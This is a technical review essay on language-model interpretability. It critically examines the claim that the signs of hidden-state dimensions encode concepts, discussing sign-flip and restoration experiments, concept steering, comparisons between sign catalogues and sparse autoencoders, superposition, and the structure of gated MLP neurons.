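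These examples suggest that interpretable directions exist in a language model's hidden states. They don't show that the stored axes are less interpretable, because Musil and Mareček didn't apply the same procedure to those axes or to random ones. Also, a language model asked to label a list of words will usually produce some label.

Musil and Mareček treat each ICA component as one-sided, unlike the binary dimensions of Bag of Dims. A large value at one end means that the feature is present, while values near zero or at the other end mean that it's absent. Zero is therefore a poor cutoff, because a tiny positive value and a very large one have the same sign. Which end is positive is also arbitrary and can change from one run of ICA to the next.

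The reasoning behind ICA suggests a way to test the stored axes without labelled concepts. If each stored dimension mostly tracked a few features, its values across many tokens should look less like a bell curve than values along random axes, which mix many features. The kurtosis test of Elhage and colleagues instead compared the dimensions of a single token. In the trained embedding models that Xiao examined, the dimensions followed a bell curve very closely, which is slight evidence against the idea that each dimension in those models tracks only a few features. But a feature found in only one word in a thousand would barely affect the overall fit, so the most extreme values should be checked especially closely.

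### The missing experiment

A rotation test of Bag of Dims would need no new training and little computing. Rotating the stored states of all 248,000 tokens in Qwen 3.5-4B's vocabulary takes about 1.6 trillion multiplications per layer, which a modern graphics card can do in seconds. It could go as follows:

1. Prepare two versions of the token states, one unchanged and one with each dimension's average subtracted.
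2. Rotate both versions with perhaps 20 different random matrices.
3. For each of the 175 concepts, find the best single axis and build a new set of axes, using the same rules as for the stored dimensions.
4. Score the new sets on isolated words, running text and ambiguous words.
5. For next-token prediction, rotate the final state, take its signs, rotate them back and apply the LM head.
6. Repeat the tests with partial rotations, like those of Bau and colleagues, and with rotations that leave the outlier dimensions alone.

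If the best single axis scored about 0.87 both before and after rotation, the case for meaningful stored dimensions would lose its main support, and Bag of Dims would be a low-compute way to measure which states are similar. If rotation lowered the score towards the 0.63–0.65 that random sets of words reach, the stored axes would matter a great deal. The sets of axes could still do well even then, since many weak signs can add up to a good detector.

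If rotation lowers the scores only when the averages are not subtracted, that would suggest it has spread a constant offset over all the axes. But subtracting the averages also leaves most dimensions positive for about half of the vocabulary, which limits their scores to about 0.75. The centred comparison should therefore also report how well each axis separates the words when the cutoff can differ from zero.

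## Do the signs cause the model's output?

Reversing the signs of hundreds of dimensions at once can sharply change what a language model predicts. *Bag of Dims* (Nalagatla, 2026), an earlier version of *The Signs Were Always There*, concludes from this that models compute with sign patterns. The experiments support only the narrower claim that large sets of dimensions affect the output. Reversing the sign of a single dimension has no noticeable effect, and several of the controls are weaker than they look.

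### Flipping a concept's signs

The main experiment starts with a coalition, a set of dimensions whose signs together stand for a concept. Here it includes every dimension with a per-dimension score above 0.6, a looser threshold than the 0.75 used for detection. As the model processes text, the experiment flips these signs at every token position in one late layer but keeps the magnitudes. It then measures the average change in the logits of the concept's words. The table shows the results for five concepts and, in brackets, the effect of flipping the same number of random dimensions.

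| Concept | Qwen 3.5-4B | Gemma 3-4B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | −11.6 (−2.2) | −20.3 (−3.6) | −1.9 (−1.2) | −5.1 (−0.9) |
| Numbers | −13.9 (−2.9) | −19.1 (−3.3) | −7.2 (−2.3) | −9.0 (−2.1) |
| Colours | −11.8 (−3.2) | −24.3 (−4.1) | −7.0 (−1.1) | −7.4 (−0.2) |
| Food | −10.1 (0.0) | −20.7 (−2.0) | −5.1 (−1.3) | −6.1 (0.0) |
| Countries | −10.2 (−1.0) | −24.5 (−4.3) | −6.2 (−3.9) | +1.2 (−2.2) |

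In 18 of the 20 cases, the logits fell by about 5 to 24. A drop of 5 makes a word about 150 times less likely relative to a word whose logit stays the same. The two exceptions were animals in Mistral 7B, where the drop was barely larger than the random one, and countries in Qwen3-32B, where the logits rose slightly. The random effects average about −2, though Nalagatla summarises them as approximately zero. For countries in Mistral 7B, they reach almost two thirds of the main effect.

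Flipping a different concept's whole coalition also lowered the target concept's logits. Nalagatla attributes this to overlap, since two coalitions typically share about 35% of their dimensions. When the flip left out the shared dimensions, the drop shrank to between 0.02 and 3.5, about the same as for random flips of equal size.

So dimensions outside a concept's coalition have little effect on that concept. But a coalition may still affect other concepts, and the overlap between coalitions suggests that it does. Flipping the whole animal coalition would presumably also lower the logits of some colours. A stricter test would flip only the dimensions that belong to "animal" and not to "colour", then check whether the animal logits fall while the colour logits don't.

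### The edits differ in size

Another control forces the same dimensions towards their expected signs instead of away from them. This changed the logits by between −2.7 and +2.1. Since both edits involve the same dimensions and magnitudes, Nalagatla concludes that the signs, rather than the magnitudes, cause the effect.

Forcing the expected signs can't serve as a control for flipping them, because the two edits move the hidden state by very different distances. For example, if a concept's expected signs in the first three dimensions are (+, −, −), flipping them in the toy state for "Paris", (1.3, −2.0, −0.5, −0.1), gives (−1.3, 2.0, 0.5, −0.1). This moves the three values by 2.6, 4.0 and 1.0, twice their magnitudes. Forcing the expected signs changes nothing, because the values already have them. Nalagatla acknowledges that forcing the expected signs is close to doing nothing, for the same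 reason.

The random flips have a milder version of this problem. They change the same number of dimensions, but the dimensions in a coalition tend to have larger magnitudes than most. If their magnitudes were twice as large as those of the random dimensions, flipping them would move the state twice as far. A fairer control would move the state the same distance in an unrelated direction.

### Hundreds of dimensions, near the output

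The effect appeared only when the experiment flipped more than about 200–500 dimensions of a coalition, and it grew with the number flipped. Nalagatla explains this as a vote in which the unflipped dimensions outnumber a few flipped ones. But there may be no real threshold, because a logit is a weighted sum rather than a vote. If the effects simply add up and flipping 1,000 dimensions lowers a logit by 20, flipping 100 of them would lower it by about 2, which is hard to distinguish from the effect of random flips.

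In Gemma 3-4B the effects must add up this way because the flip came after the last layer, with only the final normalisation and the LM head remaining. Flipping signs doesn't change how much the normalisation rescales the state, so each logit changes by exactly twice what the flipped dimensions had contributed to it, in the opposite direction. The drop of 20.3 for animals therefore means these dimensions had been adding about 10.2 to the average animal logit. You could calculate this from the hidden state and the LM head's weights without intervening. Gemma's effects are the largest in the table, but they aren't evidence that any layer computes with the signs.

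The results for Qwen 3.5-4B and Mistral 7B are more informative because eight layers followed the flip. Part of the flip's effect could still be direct, since the residual stream carries an edit past later layers to the LM head. Holding the outputs of those layers at their original values would measure the direct effect.

In Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, flipping signs at layer 48 had no effect, while flipping them at layer 60 lowered the logits of four of the five concepts. Yet the signs detected concepts about equally well at both layers (AUC 0.91 and 0.90). Nalagatla suggests that the layers after 48 rebuild the pattern from earlier context. But the flip covered every token position, so those layers would have to rebuild it from dimensions that the flip left alone or from the flipped values. In either case, a coalition can detect a concept well at a layer where the output doesn't depend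 on its signs.

### Restoring signs after corrupting a word

The best causal evidence for signs comes from an experiment that restored them. Nalagatla and colleagues corrupted the subject of a factual prompt, such as "France" in a question about its capital, which made the right answer less likely. They then restored the original signs of the subject's hidden state at one layer but kept the corrupted magnitudes.

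They report the share of the lost probability that returned. If corruption cuts an answer's probability from 60% to 20%, and restoring the signs raises it to 56%, the recovery is 36 out of 40 points, or 90%. The table gives the median recovery at four depths and the result of using random signs at each model's best early layer.

| Model | 5% depth | 25% | 50% | 75% | Random signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
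| Gemma 3-4B | 98% | 97% | 86% | 11% | −42% |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 96% | 84% | 60% | 3% | −1% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 93% | 54% | 7% | −200% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96% | 93% | 83% | 47% | −87% |
| Mamba-2.8B | 100% | 99% | 97% | 1% | −7% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 97% | 95% | 93% | 18% | −12% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 93% | 92% | 57% | 0% | −22% |
| RWKV-4-3B | 99% | 93% | 60% | 17% | −6% |

This edit comes early, unlike the flip in Gemma, so nearly the whole model processes the repaired state. The later layers evidently depend much more on the subject's signs than on its exact magnitudes. Recovery decreases with depth because the models gradually move the information from the subject to later positions, where they use it to produce the answer.

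The median of −200% for Mistral 7B suggests that the corruption was often mild. It means that random signs lowered the answer's probability further, by twice as much as the corruption had. Since a probability can't fall below zero, the corruption must have left at least two thirds of the original probability on at least half of the Mistral prompts. For example, the probability could fall from 60% to 40% with the corruption, and then to zero with random signs.

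The result also doesn't depend on single dimensions having meanings. If the clean and corrupted values both follow a bell curve around zero and their magnitudes are unrelated, the repaired state would have a cosine similarity of about 0.64 (2/π) with the clean one, compared with about 0 for a state with random signs. That is very close for vectors with thousands of dimensions, and restoring signs along randomly rotated axes would give the same similarity. At 5% depth, the state also holds little more than the token's identity, so the restored signs mainly pass that identity to the later layers.

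### Making a model write about a concept

Forcing a concept's expected signs does not make the model write about that concept, which is evidence against the idea that signs determine what it writes about. The earlier version of the paper proposed that signs carry content but that inducing a concept requires larger magnitudes. The later version instead proposes that models use some dimensions to represent a concept and others to produce it in the output.

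Nalagatla and colleagues therefore built a second set of signs from the unembedding matrix:

1. They add up the rows for a concept's words and keep the sign of each total. This gives a "write target" with one sign per dimension.
2. In a band of layers, they look at the numbers that the attention heads produce. A matrix turns these numbers into an update to the residual stream, and each number scales one column of that matrix.
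3. They compare the signs of each column with the write target and select the 150 to 300 columns that match or oppose it most strongly. They leave out columns that score about the same for every concept.
4. As the model generates text, they push the selected numbers up to a minimum strength in the direction that favours the concept. The push continues for at least six tokens and normally stops once a sign count shows that the concept is present.

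If the minimum strength is 2 and a number should be positive, a value of −0.5 becomes 2 at full strength, while a value of 3 stays the same.

The experiment covered 12 concepts with four prompts each. A language model judged each continuation, and a run counted as a success if the text referred to the concept and was at least as fluent as the model's unsteered text. The success rate was 77% for both Gemma 3-4B and Mistral 7B, 71% for Qwen3-32B and 60% for Qwen 3.5-4B. With 48 runs per model, these rates are uncertain by about 12 to 14 percentage points. Across the four models, steering toward food succeeded in 15 of 16 runs and steering toward body parts in seven of 16. Steering toward weapons never succeeded on Qwen3-32B.

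Some of the successes are convincing. Gemma, steered towards animals, continued "Yesterday I went to the" with a visit to a zoo and a list that included a monkey, a tiger and a giraffe. Others are more doubtful. Qwen 3.5-4B, steered towards fruit, wrote about "the fruit of her labors", and Qwen3-32B, steered towards countries, described a walk "into the country where the land stretched". In these two cases, the method seems to have produced only the concept's name. The rates should also be compared with how often unsteered text mentions each concept, since a trip to a market could easily involve food without steering.

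The method also doesn't isolate the effect of the signs. It uses the signs to choose columns, but then adds those columns' actual weights to the residual stream, at a strength chosen for each model. This is similar to ordinary steering, in which researchers add a vector to the hidden state. In image and audio classifiers, a target with shuffled signs had no effect, so the choice of signs seems to matter there.

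### Are the reading and writing dimensions really different?

To support their new explanation, Nalagatla and colleagues report a rank correlation of only 0.01–0.11 between how strongly a dimension's sign detects a concept and that dimension's sign in the write target. They conclude that the dimensions for reading a concept barely overlap with those for writing it.

But this measure could be near zero even if the two sets were identical. Detection strength has no sign, because it measures only how far a dimension's score is from 0.5, whereas the write target is positive or negative. Suppose four dimensions have detection strengths of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and the write target is (+, −, +, −). The correlation is zero, because one of the two strong detectors and one of the two weak detectors have positive targets. Yet the signs that detect the concept could also be (+, −, +, −), matching the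 write target exactly. A better test would compare the signs that detect the concept with those of the write target, and separately compare detection strength with the size of the output weights.

On a second, more informative measure, the dimensions that matter most in the write target had average per-dimension scores of 0.55 to 0.61, while the best detectors score above 0.85. The dimensions most important for writing are therefore mostly not the best ones for reading. They still have some value for reading, since a typical dimension would score only about 0.53 on random sets of 50 words. Three of the four averages are at or just above 0.6, the threshold for including a dimension in the sign-flip experiment, so many of these writing dimensions were probably in the flipped coalitions too.

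The choice of layer could explain some of the remaining difference. In Mistral 7B and Qwen 3.5-4B, the comparison used detection scores from layer 24, but the unembedding matrix is applied to the state after layer 32. The earlier version of the paper found that a concept's dimensions at one layer overlap with those at another only about as much as expected by chance. Gemma's detection scores came from its last layer, and its correlation was the highest of the four. In an image classifier, the correlation rose from 0.02 in the early and middle layers to 0.44 at the last.

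The sign flips in Gemma are direct evidence against a clean split between dimensions that detect a concept and dimensions that affect the output. Before the flips, the dimensions that detected animals added about 10 to the average animal logit, so as a group they did both.

### When the same edit has opposite effects

Even if a pattern in the hidden state always means the same thing, its effect on the output may depend on the prompt. In *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, Shu (2026) gave two small language models pairs of facts, such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue", and asked about one of the two people. A direction in the hidden state showed whether the two colours were the same or different. This information was spread so widely that any one of four separate blocks of dimensions was enough to rank the states correctly for all 256 new pairs of names. This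 redundancy could also explain why flipping a few dimensions has so little effect.

Shu then added a fixed amount of this direction to an attention layer's output and measured how much this favoured the correct colour over the wrong one. The experiment used two prompt formats, Direct and Alias, and two pairs of possible answers. The table gives the average effect for 52 pairs of names, in thousandths of a logit.

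| Model | Possible answers | Direct prompt | Alias prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | red, blue | +6.5 | −1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | orange, purple | +6.3 | −3.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | red, blue | +2.4 | +2.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | orange, purple | +2.3 | +0.1 |

In Qwen2.5, the same edit helped the correct answer with one prompt and hurt it with the other. The model chose correctly between red and blue 82% of the time with the Alias prompt, so the reversal wasn't due to an inability to handle that prompt. In Llama, the effect didn't reverse, but with orange and purple it was too small for Shu to distinguish from zero. The two prompts differed in wording, length and the position of the question, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. The effects are about a thousand times smaller than those of the sign flips.

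The same small edit can raise the output on one prompt and lower it on another, because the output's sensitivity to each dimension depends on the later layers, and therefore on the prompt. The edit changes the output by roughly the sum, over all dimensions, of the edit times that sensitivity. Suppose the edit is (1, −2). If the sensitivities are (0.3, −0.1) on one prompt, the output rises by 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. If they are (0.1, 0.2) on another, the second dimension has the opposite effect, and the output changes by 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3.

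The companion study *Shared relations, specific choices* (Shu, 2026) shows that the edit couldn't favour correct answers without such differences in sensitivity. If it always pushed equally hard towards "blue", it would help when blue was right and do equal harm when red was right. The study also found that in Llama-3.2-1B, paths through attention alone worked against the correct answer, while paths through both attention and MLP layers partly offset this effect.

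Some components keep the same role when the prompt changes. Shu slightly weakened pairs of attention heads chosen because they reinforced or opposed the edit, and the pairs kept those roles with both prompt formats. But in an image model, weakening one group of 384 neurons increased the average effect of a background change on one comparison between bird species and reduced it on another from the same run of the model. Only 97 of 264 individual images showed both changes.

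These experiments don't test individual signs, since Shu added a vector that combines many dimensions. By the same arithmetic, though, flipping the sign of a single dimension changes the output by roughly −2 times its value times the output's sensitivity to it, and that sensitivity can be positive in one prompt and negative in another. In the final hidden state, however, the sensitivity of a token's logit is a fixed weight in the LM head, apart from the rescaling by normalisation, so a positive value always pushes a given token's logit in the same direction.

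In earlier layers, a dimension could be reliably positive for country names but make them more likely in one prompt and less likely in another. Its sign would then help someone interpret the hidden state without having a consistent effect on the model's output. One could measure how common this is by flipping the same coalition in many prompts and counting how often the effect changes direction. Averaging the logit change across prompts can hide these reversals.

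## Can a catalogue of sign patterns replace a trained dictionary of features?

A catalogue of sign patterns can classify documents about as well as a trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) if the classifier can use around fifty entries at once. With only one or two entries, the SAE is usually better at both recognising and removing a topic. The catalogue takes far fewer resources to make, but it only contains concepts that a list of tokens can express.

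### Finding concepts without labels

The 175 concepts in the earlier tests came from word lists that people had written. Nalagatla and colleagues also search for concepts without any lists. They run every token in the vocabulary through the model alone and record whether each dimension is above or below its average. (Without this adjustment, dimensions that are almost always positive would dominate the comparisons.) They then take each token in turn as a seed:

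1. They collect the 60 tokens whose signs agree with the seed's on the most dimensions.
2. They pick out the dimensions that divide this group, meaning those on which at most 60% of the neighbours share the seed's sign.
3. They cluster the neighbours by their signs on these dimensions, into at most ten clusters, and discard clusters with fewer than eight tokens.
4. They accept a cluster if membership makes a token's signs easier to predict.
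5. They merge clusters from different seeds if the tokens found in both make up at least 90% of the tokens found in either.

The neighbours of the seed "France" are a mix of capitals, countries and French words. Clustering separates the names for its capital, "Paris" and the Italian "Parigi", from the names of other countries such as Spain and Italy.

Step 4 is a compression test. Recording a sign that is equally likely to be positive or negative takes one bit. If 90% of a cluster's members share the same sign in a dimension, recording it takes about 0.47 bits per member. A cluster passes if it saves at least one bit per member more than a random group of the same size. This threshold seems low, since two dimensions with 90% agreement would together save about one bit per member, and the models have thousands of dimensions.

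Nalagatla and colleagues check the results by building a sign pattern from half of a cluster's tokens and testing whether it distinguishes the other half from random tokens. The average AUC is at least 0.985 in every catalogue. But tokens share a cluster because their signs are similar, so a pattern from one half should pick out the other whether or not the cluster means anything to a person. Nobody labelled the clusters, so we don't know what share of them people could name.

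A better check is to run the search on untrained models with random weights. In 200 attempts per model, it found no clusters in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B, and one in Mistral 7B that included "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo". Training is evidently necessary for the clusters to appear.

### Why the number of concepts is a choice

The search produces very large catalogues, whether it uses the hidden states three quarters of the way through the model or just the embeddings.

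| Model | Dimensions | Tokens in vocabulary | Concepts from embeddings | Concepts from hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 32,000 | 37,327 | 81,006 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 152,000 | 140,500 | 286,123 |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 2,560 | 248,000 | 400,164 | 682,323 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 2,560 | 262,000 | 480,798 | 422,645 |

These numbers depend heavily on the procedure. It uses every token as a seed, so a larger vocabulary gives more chances to find a cluster. The two models with the most dimensions have the smallest catalogues, and all four models have between 1.6 and 2.8 hidden-state concepts per token.

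The number of concepts also depends on the merge threshold. A typical cluster has about 18 tokens. If two such clusters share 17 tokens, they contain 19 different tokens between them, so their overlap is 17/19, or 89%, and they count as two concepts. With a lower threshold, they would count as one. For one of the tests below, Nalagatla and colleagues merged a Gemma catalogue down to 16,000 entries. They say the count isn't the total number of concepts in the model, because the threshold determines it.

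The reported average overlap between concepts is 0.000, but this doesn't rule out near-duplicates. If each of 400,000 concepts had ten close copies with 80% overlap, the average over all pairs would still be 0.00002, which rounds to 0.000.

The size of an SAE's dictionary is also a choice. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models. For Gemma 3-4B, Nalagatla and colleagues compare their catalogues mainly with the 16,384-feature versions of these SAEs.

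### Recognising single words

The first comparison uses 153 of the hand-made concepts. For each concept, 80% of the words are used to build two detectors and the rest to test them. The sign detector keeps every dimension that separates the 80% well enough. The SAE detector is the single feature with the highest average activation on those same words. Both detectors rank the test words against 20,000 other tokens.

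Sign detectors had a mean AUC of 0.990, compared with 0.971 for single SAE features, and did better on 113 concepts. But a typical sign detector used 41 dimensions. An SAE feature is also zero for most tokens, so any concept word it misses ties with most of the vocabulary. A feature active for 94% of a concept's words and for nothing else would have an AUC of 0.97.

SAE features are known to have gaps of this kind. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes feature absorption, in which a feature for words starting with "S" might be active for 95% of them but not for an arbitrary 5%, because more specific features represent those words instead. Training rewards this because the SAE uses one fewer active feature.

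The choice of SAE feature may also have reduced accuracy somewhat. Selecting features by their activation on positive examples alone could pick one that is active for almost everything, whereas Karvonen and colleagues compare activation on positive and negative examples. The typical concept also had only 11 usable words, which leaves about two for each test. Nalagatla and colleagues trained a classifier to combine several SAE features, but with about nine words to learn from, its AUC varied erratically between 0.82 and 0.97.

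### Classifying documents

SAEs learn from running text, so a test on documents suits them better. Sparse probing measures how well a few dictionary entries can identify a document's class, such as its news topic:

1. Average each entry's activation over all the tokens in a document.
2. Find the *k* entries whose averages differ most between the class and other documents in the training set.
3. Train a linear classifier on these *k* averages and measure its accuracy on new documents.

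Nalagatla and colleagues applied their 16,000-entry catalogue to four datasets, covering news topics, encyclopedia categories, languages and professions. They had built the catalogue from the unembedding matrix alone, without running the model.

| Entries used (*k*) | SAE accuracy | Sign catalogue accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.837 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.880 |
| 5 | 0.940 | 0.921 |
| 10 | 0.947 | 0.936 |
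| 20 | 0.949 | 0.945 |
| 50 | 0.944 | 0.946 |

The SAE's advantage shrinks from 5.4 percentage points to zero. A single SAE feature can respond to a topic as broad as sports articles, but the catalogue's entries cover groups of tokens, such as names of sports, so a classifier has to combine several of them.

The same catalogue also did fairly well against SAEs trained for other layers. At layer 19, the catalogue and the SAE scored about the same using a single entry, and at layer 32 they did so using fifty. At layer 5, the catalogue was 3 to 7 points behind throughout. On two of the datasets, an SAE with 262,144 features did no better than the catalogue at any *k*.

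However, the result depends on the zero point from which signs are measured. On two datasets, the catalogue was 0.059 behind the SAE at *k* = 1 when signs were measured from the average over isolated tokens, but only 0.018 behind when they were measured from the average over running text. The two averages differ in sign on 48.5% of dimensions. Computing the better average requires some text, but almost any text will do, since an average from Wikipedia worked equally well.

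Matching an SAE on this kind of task is a modest achievement. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE features on 113 classification tasks. For each task, they used validation data to choose among five ordinary methods that work directly on hidden states, such as logistic regression. Adding SAE classifiers to the choices slightly lowered the average score. SAEs also didn't help on average when training examples were scarce or unbalanced, and they did worse than logistic regression when examples were mislabelled. The comparison with the sign catalogue would therefore be more informative if it included a plain classifier on the hidden states.

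The catalogue's clearest advantage is how little compute it needs. Computing the hidden states of all 152,000 tokens in Qwen3-32B took about 11 minutes on four graphics cards, not counting the search for neighbours. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) needed about 12 hours on one card to train each SAE, even though they used smaller models.

### Removing a concept

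A good dictionary should also make it possible to remove one concept without disturbing others. Karvonen and colleagues measure this with targeted probe perturbation. They train a separate classifier for each class, remove the dictionary entries most relevant to one class from the hidden states, and measure how much each classifier's accuracy drops. The score is the drop for the targeted class minus the average drop for the others. If accuracy for sports falls by 10 percentage points and accuracy for the other classes falls by 2 on average, the score is 0.08.

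Removing an SAE feature means subtracting its contribution from the hidden state. A sign pattern doesn't specify an amount to subtract, so Nalagatla and colleagues work out how much of each chosen pattern best fits the state and subtract that. They then rescale the edit to match the size of the SAE edit. This makes the comparison fairer, but the removal then uses magnitudes as well as signs.

| Entries removed | Sign catalogue | SAE |
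|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| 50 | 0.044 | 0.027 |

Removing one or two sign patterns had no selective effect. From 5 to 20 entries, the differences were within the margin of error, and at 50 the catalogue scored 0.018 higher, with a margin of error of 0.017. All the scores were small, partly because the edits removed at most 2.4% of the state.

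This test used a different catalogue from the one that classified documents. It had 422,645 entries, about 26 times as many as the SAE, and came from the hidden states at the SAE's layer. When Nalagatla and colleagues swapped the two catalogues, each did worse than the SAE, by 0.01 to 0.03 for removal and by 0.01 to 0.02 for classifying documents using 5 to 20 entries. So the results don't show that one catalogue can replace an SAE for both purposes.

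### Counting patterns is not counting concepts

Nalagatla and colleagues argue that sign patterns remove much of the need for superposition, because there are so many patterns that concepts don't each need a separate direction. In a pattern, each dimension must be positive, must be negative, or can have either sign. D dimensions therefore give 3^D − 1 patterns, excluding the one that constrains no dimension. Two dimensions give eight patterns, and 2,560 give a number with more than 1,200 digits.

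Counting the available sign patterns doesn't show how many concepts one hidden state can hold at once, because a state has only one sign per dimension. Suppose "animal" requires dimensions 1, 2 and 3 to be (+, +, −), and "food" requires dimensions 3, 4 and 5 to be (+, +, −). The word "chicken" belongs to both, but dimension 3 can't be both positive and negative, so the state can match one concept completely and the other on only two of its three dimensions.

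Such conflicts affect larger patterns less. If two concepts have 300 dimensions each and overlap on 35% of them, which is typical of the sets in the sign-flip experiments, they share 105. If half of those need opposite signs, a state that takes each concept's sign on half of the conflicting dimensions still matches each concept on about 91% of its dimensions.

The difficulty grows with the number of concepts present. Suppose several concepts have random sign patterns over the same 300 dimensions, and each dimension takes the sign that most of those patterns have there. With nine concepts, each concept's pattern would match on about 64% of dimensions. With 101, each would match on only 54%, while an absent concept's pattern would match on 50%, give or take 3 points. It would then be hard to tell which concepts were present. This is the interference that superposition predicts.

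A sign pattern is a direction whose weights are 1, −1 or 0. If Qwen 3.5-4B stores 682,323 concepts as overlapping patterns in 2,560 dimensions, that is superposition. Two concepts can need opposite signs on the same dimension even when they have no tokens in common, so the small token overlap that Nalagatla and colleagues point out doesn't rule out superposition.

### What the toy networks add

Because sign counts worked in their toy networks, Nalagatla and colleagues argue that signs are enough to read features even when directions overlap. They don't claim to refute superposition, but they do suggest that real transformers aren't under the kind of pressure that makes features interfere.

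Their evidence is that interference falls when the toy networks have more dimensions. With five dimensions, three to four features shared each dimension, and the average overlap between feature directions (absolute cosine) was about 0.33. With twenty, the overlap was 0.05–0.07. The mutual information between the signs of two dimensions also fell, from 0.043–0.071 bits to about 0.006, close to the 0.0003–0.0036 bits in the four language models.

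But we should also expect low values if a wide model stores many overlapping features. In 2,560 dimensions, two random directions have an average overlap of only 0.016, however many directions there are. More features also make the dimensions less correlated. If independent, equally strong features have random directions, the typical correlation between two dimensions is about one divided by the square root of the number of features, or 0.25 for 16 features and 0.01 for 10,000. Weak correlations between dimensions therefore don't show whether a model has little superposition or a lot.

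### What trained dictionaries recover

Recent tests suggest that SAEs often don't recover the features they should if superposition is real. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The SAEs mostly found the common features.

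TopK keeps a fixed number of features active for each input, and recovered 99.9% when all the features were equally common. But it is sensitive to that number. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites another artificial test in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% with 20 active features to 23.4% with 50. Real SAEs also vary between training runs. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learned substantially different features.

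Nobody has a list of the true features in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for ordinary ones, 0.69 against 0.72 in sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 when editing facts.

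A cosine of 0.8 still allows the direction to have an overlap of 0.6 with something the SAE has learned. When the directions were completely fixed, the editing score fell to 0.57–0.62, so learning them matters for some purposes. In sparse probing, though, even fixed random directions matched the ordinary SAE at one setting, with a score of 0.70 using a single feature. Among tens of thousands of features, some will fit any given class by chance. The sign catalogue also matched an SAE in sparse probing, so that comparison needs a control with 16,000 random sign patterns.

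Nalagatla and colleagues also cite "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers" as a reason to doubt SAEs. Their reference list names other authors, but the paper is by Heap, Lawson, Farnik and Aitchison (2025), and it now has a more cautious title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to judge which tokens activate it.

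In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for the random models as for the trained ones, especially at larger sizes. They were close to useless in a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared. A random transformer still treats each token consistently, so an SAE can find features that respond to a single token, and these are easy to describe. Only in the trained models did features in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens. Heap and colleagues conclude that the usual scores don't capture this difference, not that SAEs learn nothing from training.

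Nalagatla and colleagues say that this problem doesn't affect Bag of Dims, because its scores drop sharply on untrained models. But the two tests measure different things. Theirs measures whether words that belong to the same concept, such as "France" and "Spain", have similar signs, and there is no reason to expect that with random weights. A feature for the single token "France" would fail that test and still be easy to describe. For a fair comparison, one could train an SAE on an untrained Gemma 3-4B and score its best features on the same 175 concepts.

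## Are the neurons inside MLP layers easier to read one at a time?

MLP neurons are probably easier to read one at a time than hidden-state dimensions, although it depends on what someone wants to learn from them. Several studies from 2026 found that most neurons in current language models have a main role that people can describe, at least when the neuron is strongly active. Most of this evidence doesn't extend to hidden-state dimensions. A nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which fixes the neurons' axes, and nothing comparable fixes the axes of the residual stream.

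### Why rotation breaks neurons

Rotating a model's hidden states doesn't change its outputs if we rotate the weights to match, but this doesn't work for neurons. Suppose two neurons compute weighted sums of 2 and −1, and the nonlinearity replaces negative numbers with zero, giving (2, 0). If we first rotate the sums by 53 degrees, they become (2, 1), which the nonlinearity doesn't change. Rotating back gives (2, −1) instead of (2, 0), so the rotated network computes something different.

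A model can store its MLP neurons in a different order without changing its outputs, but each neuron remains a separate unit. By contrast, a hidden-state dimension in a rotated copy of the model can mix thousands of the original dimensions.

Even with fixed axes, training can make one neuron respond to several unrelated features, as in the earlier example of a one-neuron network that predicted better when its neuron responded to two.

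### How a gated neuron gets its sign

Most current language models use SwiGLU neurons, which have two sets of input weights. One set produces a number called the gate and the other a number called up. The activation is:

activation = SiLU(gate) × up, where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

SiLU returns a large positive gate value almost unchanged and maps a large negative one to almost zero. In between, its output dips slightly below zero, to a minimum of about −0.28.

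| Gate | Up | SiLU(gate) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.7 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.5 |
| −6 | 2 | −0.01 | −0.03 |

A neuron's activation has the same sign as its up value when the gate is positive and the opposite sign when the gate is negative, though activations in the second case are usually small. A positive activation can therefore come from gate and up values that are both positive or both negative, and only its size suggests which.

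An activation of 5.7 adds 5.7 times the neuron's fixed output vector, w, to the residual stream, and an activation of −5.7 subtracts the same amount. If adding w makes "hot" more likely and "cold" less likely, subtracting it does the reverse. The texts that produce large positive activations may also have little in common with those that produce large negative ones. Researchers therefore treat positive and negative activations as separate poles, which can have different functions.

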